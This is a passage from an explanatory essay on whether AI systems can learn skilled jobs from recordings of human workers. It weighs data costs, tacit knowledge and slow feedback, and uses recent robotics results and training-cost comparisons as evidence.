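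Money is less of a problem. If each person received an extra $10,000, recording 1,000 different jobs would cost $10 billion, and AI companies already spend tens of billions a year on compute.

Four-month recordings also have gaps that recording more people can't fill. They would contain no year-long project from start to finish, and they would rarely show how an early decision turned out. They also wouldn't show what would have happened if a worker had done something else. An AI system would still need to try the work itself and make some mistakes.

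Companies may refuse to take part, because their knowledge of their business often keeps competitors out. AI suppliers currently win customers by promising never to train on their data. Davidson thinks an AI company could offer a firm more than its expected future profits, perhaps in the AI company's shares. The AI company could instead train a private version of the model that works only for the firm that supplied the data. That would protect the firm's secrets but leave much less data to learn from.

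| Who records for four months | Years of experience | Compared with ten years in the job |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people across an industry | 333 | 33 times as much |
| 100 people at a large firm | 33 | 3.3 times as much |
| 20 people in one department | 6.7 | two-thirds as much |

With only 20 people, the model would have to learn roughly as efficiently as a person does, although it could bring general knowledge of the trade from elsewhere, like an experienced new employee. Staff may also resist training their replacements. Davidson expects competition to overcome most of this, because firms that hold out would fall behind their rivals. He guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion. State schools, courts and many hospitals face much less competitive pressure.

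Skilled people also know a lot that they can't put into words. Transformer points out that recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current training methods. The narration that Reed imagines from TSMC's staff would help, but only with what they notice themselves doing. Apprentices pick up some unspoken knowledge by watching, so a learner as good as a person should too. But apprentices also do the work themselves while someone corrects them.

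Slow feedback is harder to get around. A case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, cited by Transformer, found that self-driving cars followed a similar path to AlphaZero but took decades instead of hours, because safety limited how fast developers could complete each round of learning. If a decision takes a year to prove right or wrong, five rounds of trial and error take five years, however many copies of the AI work in parallel. Testing whether a drug slows ageing might take 60 years. Human experts have to wait for these results too, so slow feedback does more to limit how far AI can surpass them than to stop it from matching them.

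### What robots have needed

Robotics is the closest thing to a test of this dispute, because robot developers never had an archive like the web. They usually use the method Reed would expect. An interviewee in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* explains that someone guides the robot through a task hundreds of times by remote control, and developers train a model on the recordings. The interviewee had expected tasks such as inserting a key or spreading peanut butter to require a sense of touch, but more video demonstrations were enough.

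Adapting a trained model takes less data. Parada (2026) reports in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that one of Google DeepMind's models can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. That is about as long as Patel says a person needs to learn to operate a new robot arm, but the model has already trained on other robots.

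In November 2026 Google announced a stronger model. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, lists some of the gains over an earlier model. The success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging cup, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

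The new model also helped a humanoid robot sort metal brackets on working Mercedes-Benz production lines, with 96% success. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the company did not disclose how many trials it ran or how long they took. If the 96% applies to each part, a robot collecting ten parts would get all of them right about two-thirds of the time.

General language models have improved at robotics even faster. According to Williams, earlier ones mostly gave high-level instructions and left the movements to a separate robot model. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, could specify the gripper's exact positions itself. When the robotics company XDOF tested it on 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot, it succeeded 19.6% of the time. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It could also unfold a T-shirt,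 which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks general language models first and second, ahead of every dedicated robot model.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test closer to learning a new job. Each language model controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. It practiced each task five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

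The results varied widely by task. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. A person would be unlikely to fail at either task after five practice attempts.

These results count against Reed's view that models gain only the skills they practise, if the general models had little robot practice in training. Williams links Astra's ability to a jump in spatial reasoning that also showed in its 3D models of houses and car transmissions. If Williams is right, a trained network applied a skill in a new field. Davidson's argument doesn't require such transfer, and his claim about a new learning algorithm remains untested.

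Other software may account for some of this success. In Anthropic's robot experiments, language models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but did much better when they supervised a controller trained in advance. Speed is also a serious limit. Williams notes that Astra had to pause for seconds to plan its next movement, and that it is too large to run on board a robot.

### Why inefficient training can still pay

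An AI company can make money from a skill even if its models need more data than a person to learn it. Patel points out that a person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent developer would never be worth training. A model that needs this much data can still be worth training, because the company can spread the cost over billions of sessions. The table uses invented figures to compare a person who costs $50,000 to train with a model that costs 2,000 times as much to train for the same work.

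| Learner | Training cost | Times the skill is used | Training cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, 2,000 clients a year for 30 years | $50,000 | 60,000 | $0.83 |
| Model, common skill | $100 million | 1 billion | $0.10 |
| Model, rare skill | $100 million | 10,000 | $10,000 |

This favours common tasks, such as formatting documents or preparing routine accounts. It doesn't work for knowledge that only one office needs, or for a problem that comes up once. Patel thinks many jobs, including software engineering, involve such problems every day. In June 2026 he was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would rise by 2028.

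Spreading the cost pays for the slow route that Reed expects, though it doesn't make data arrive sooner. A company can sell a model that handles the common parts of a job, learn from its failures if customers agree to share them, and use the revenue to train the next version. Reed suggests that AI companies may take over industries one at a time and run the businesses themselves, in which case they also wouldn't have to ask for the data.
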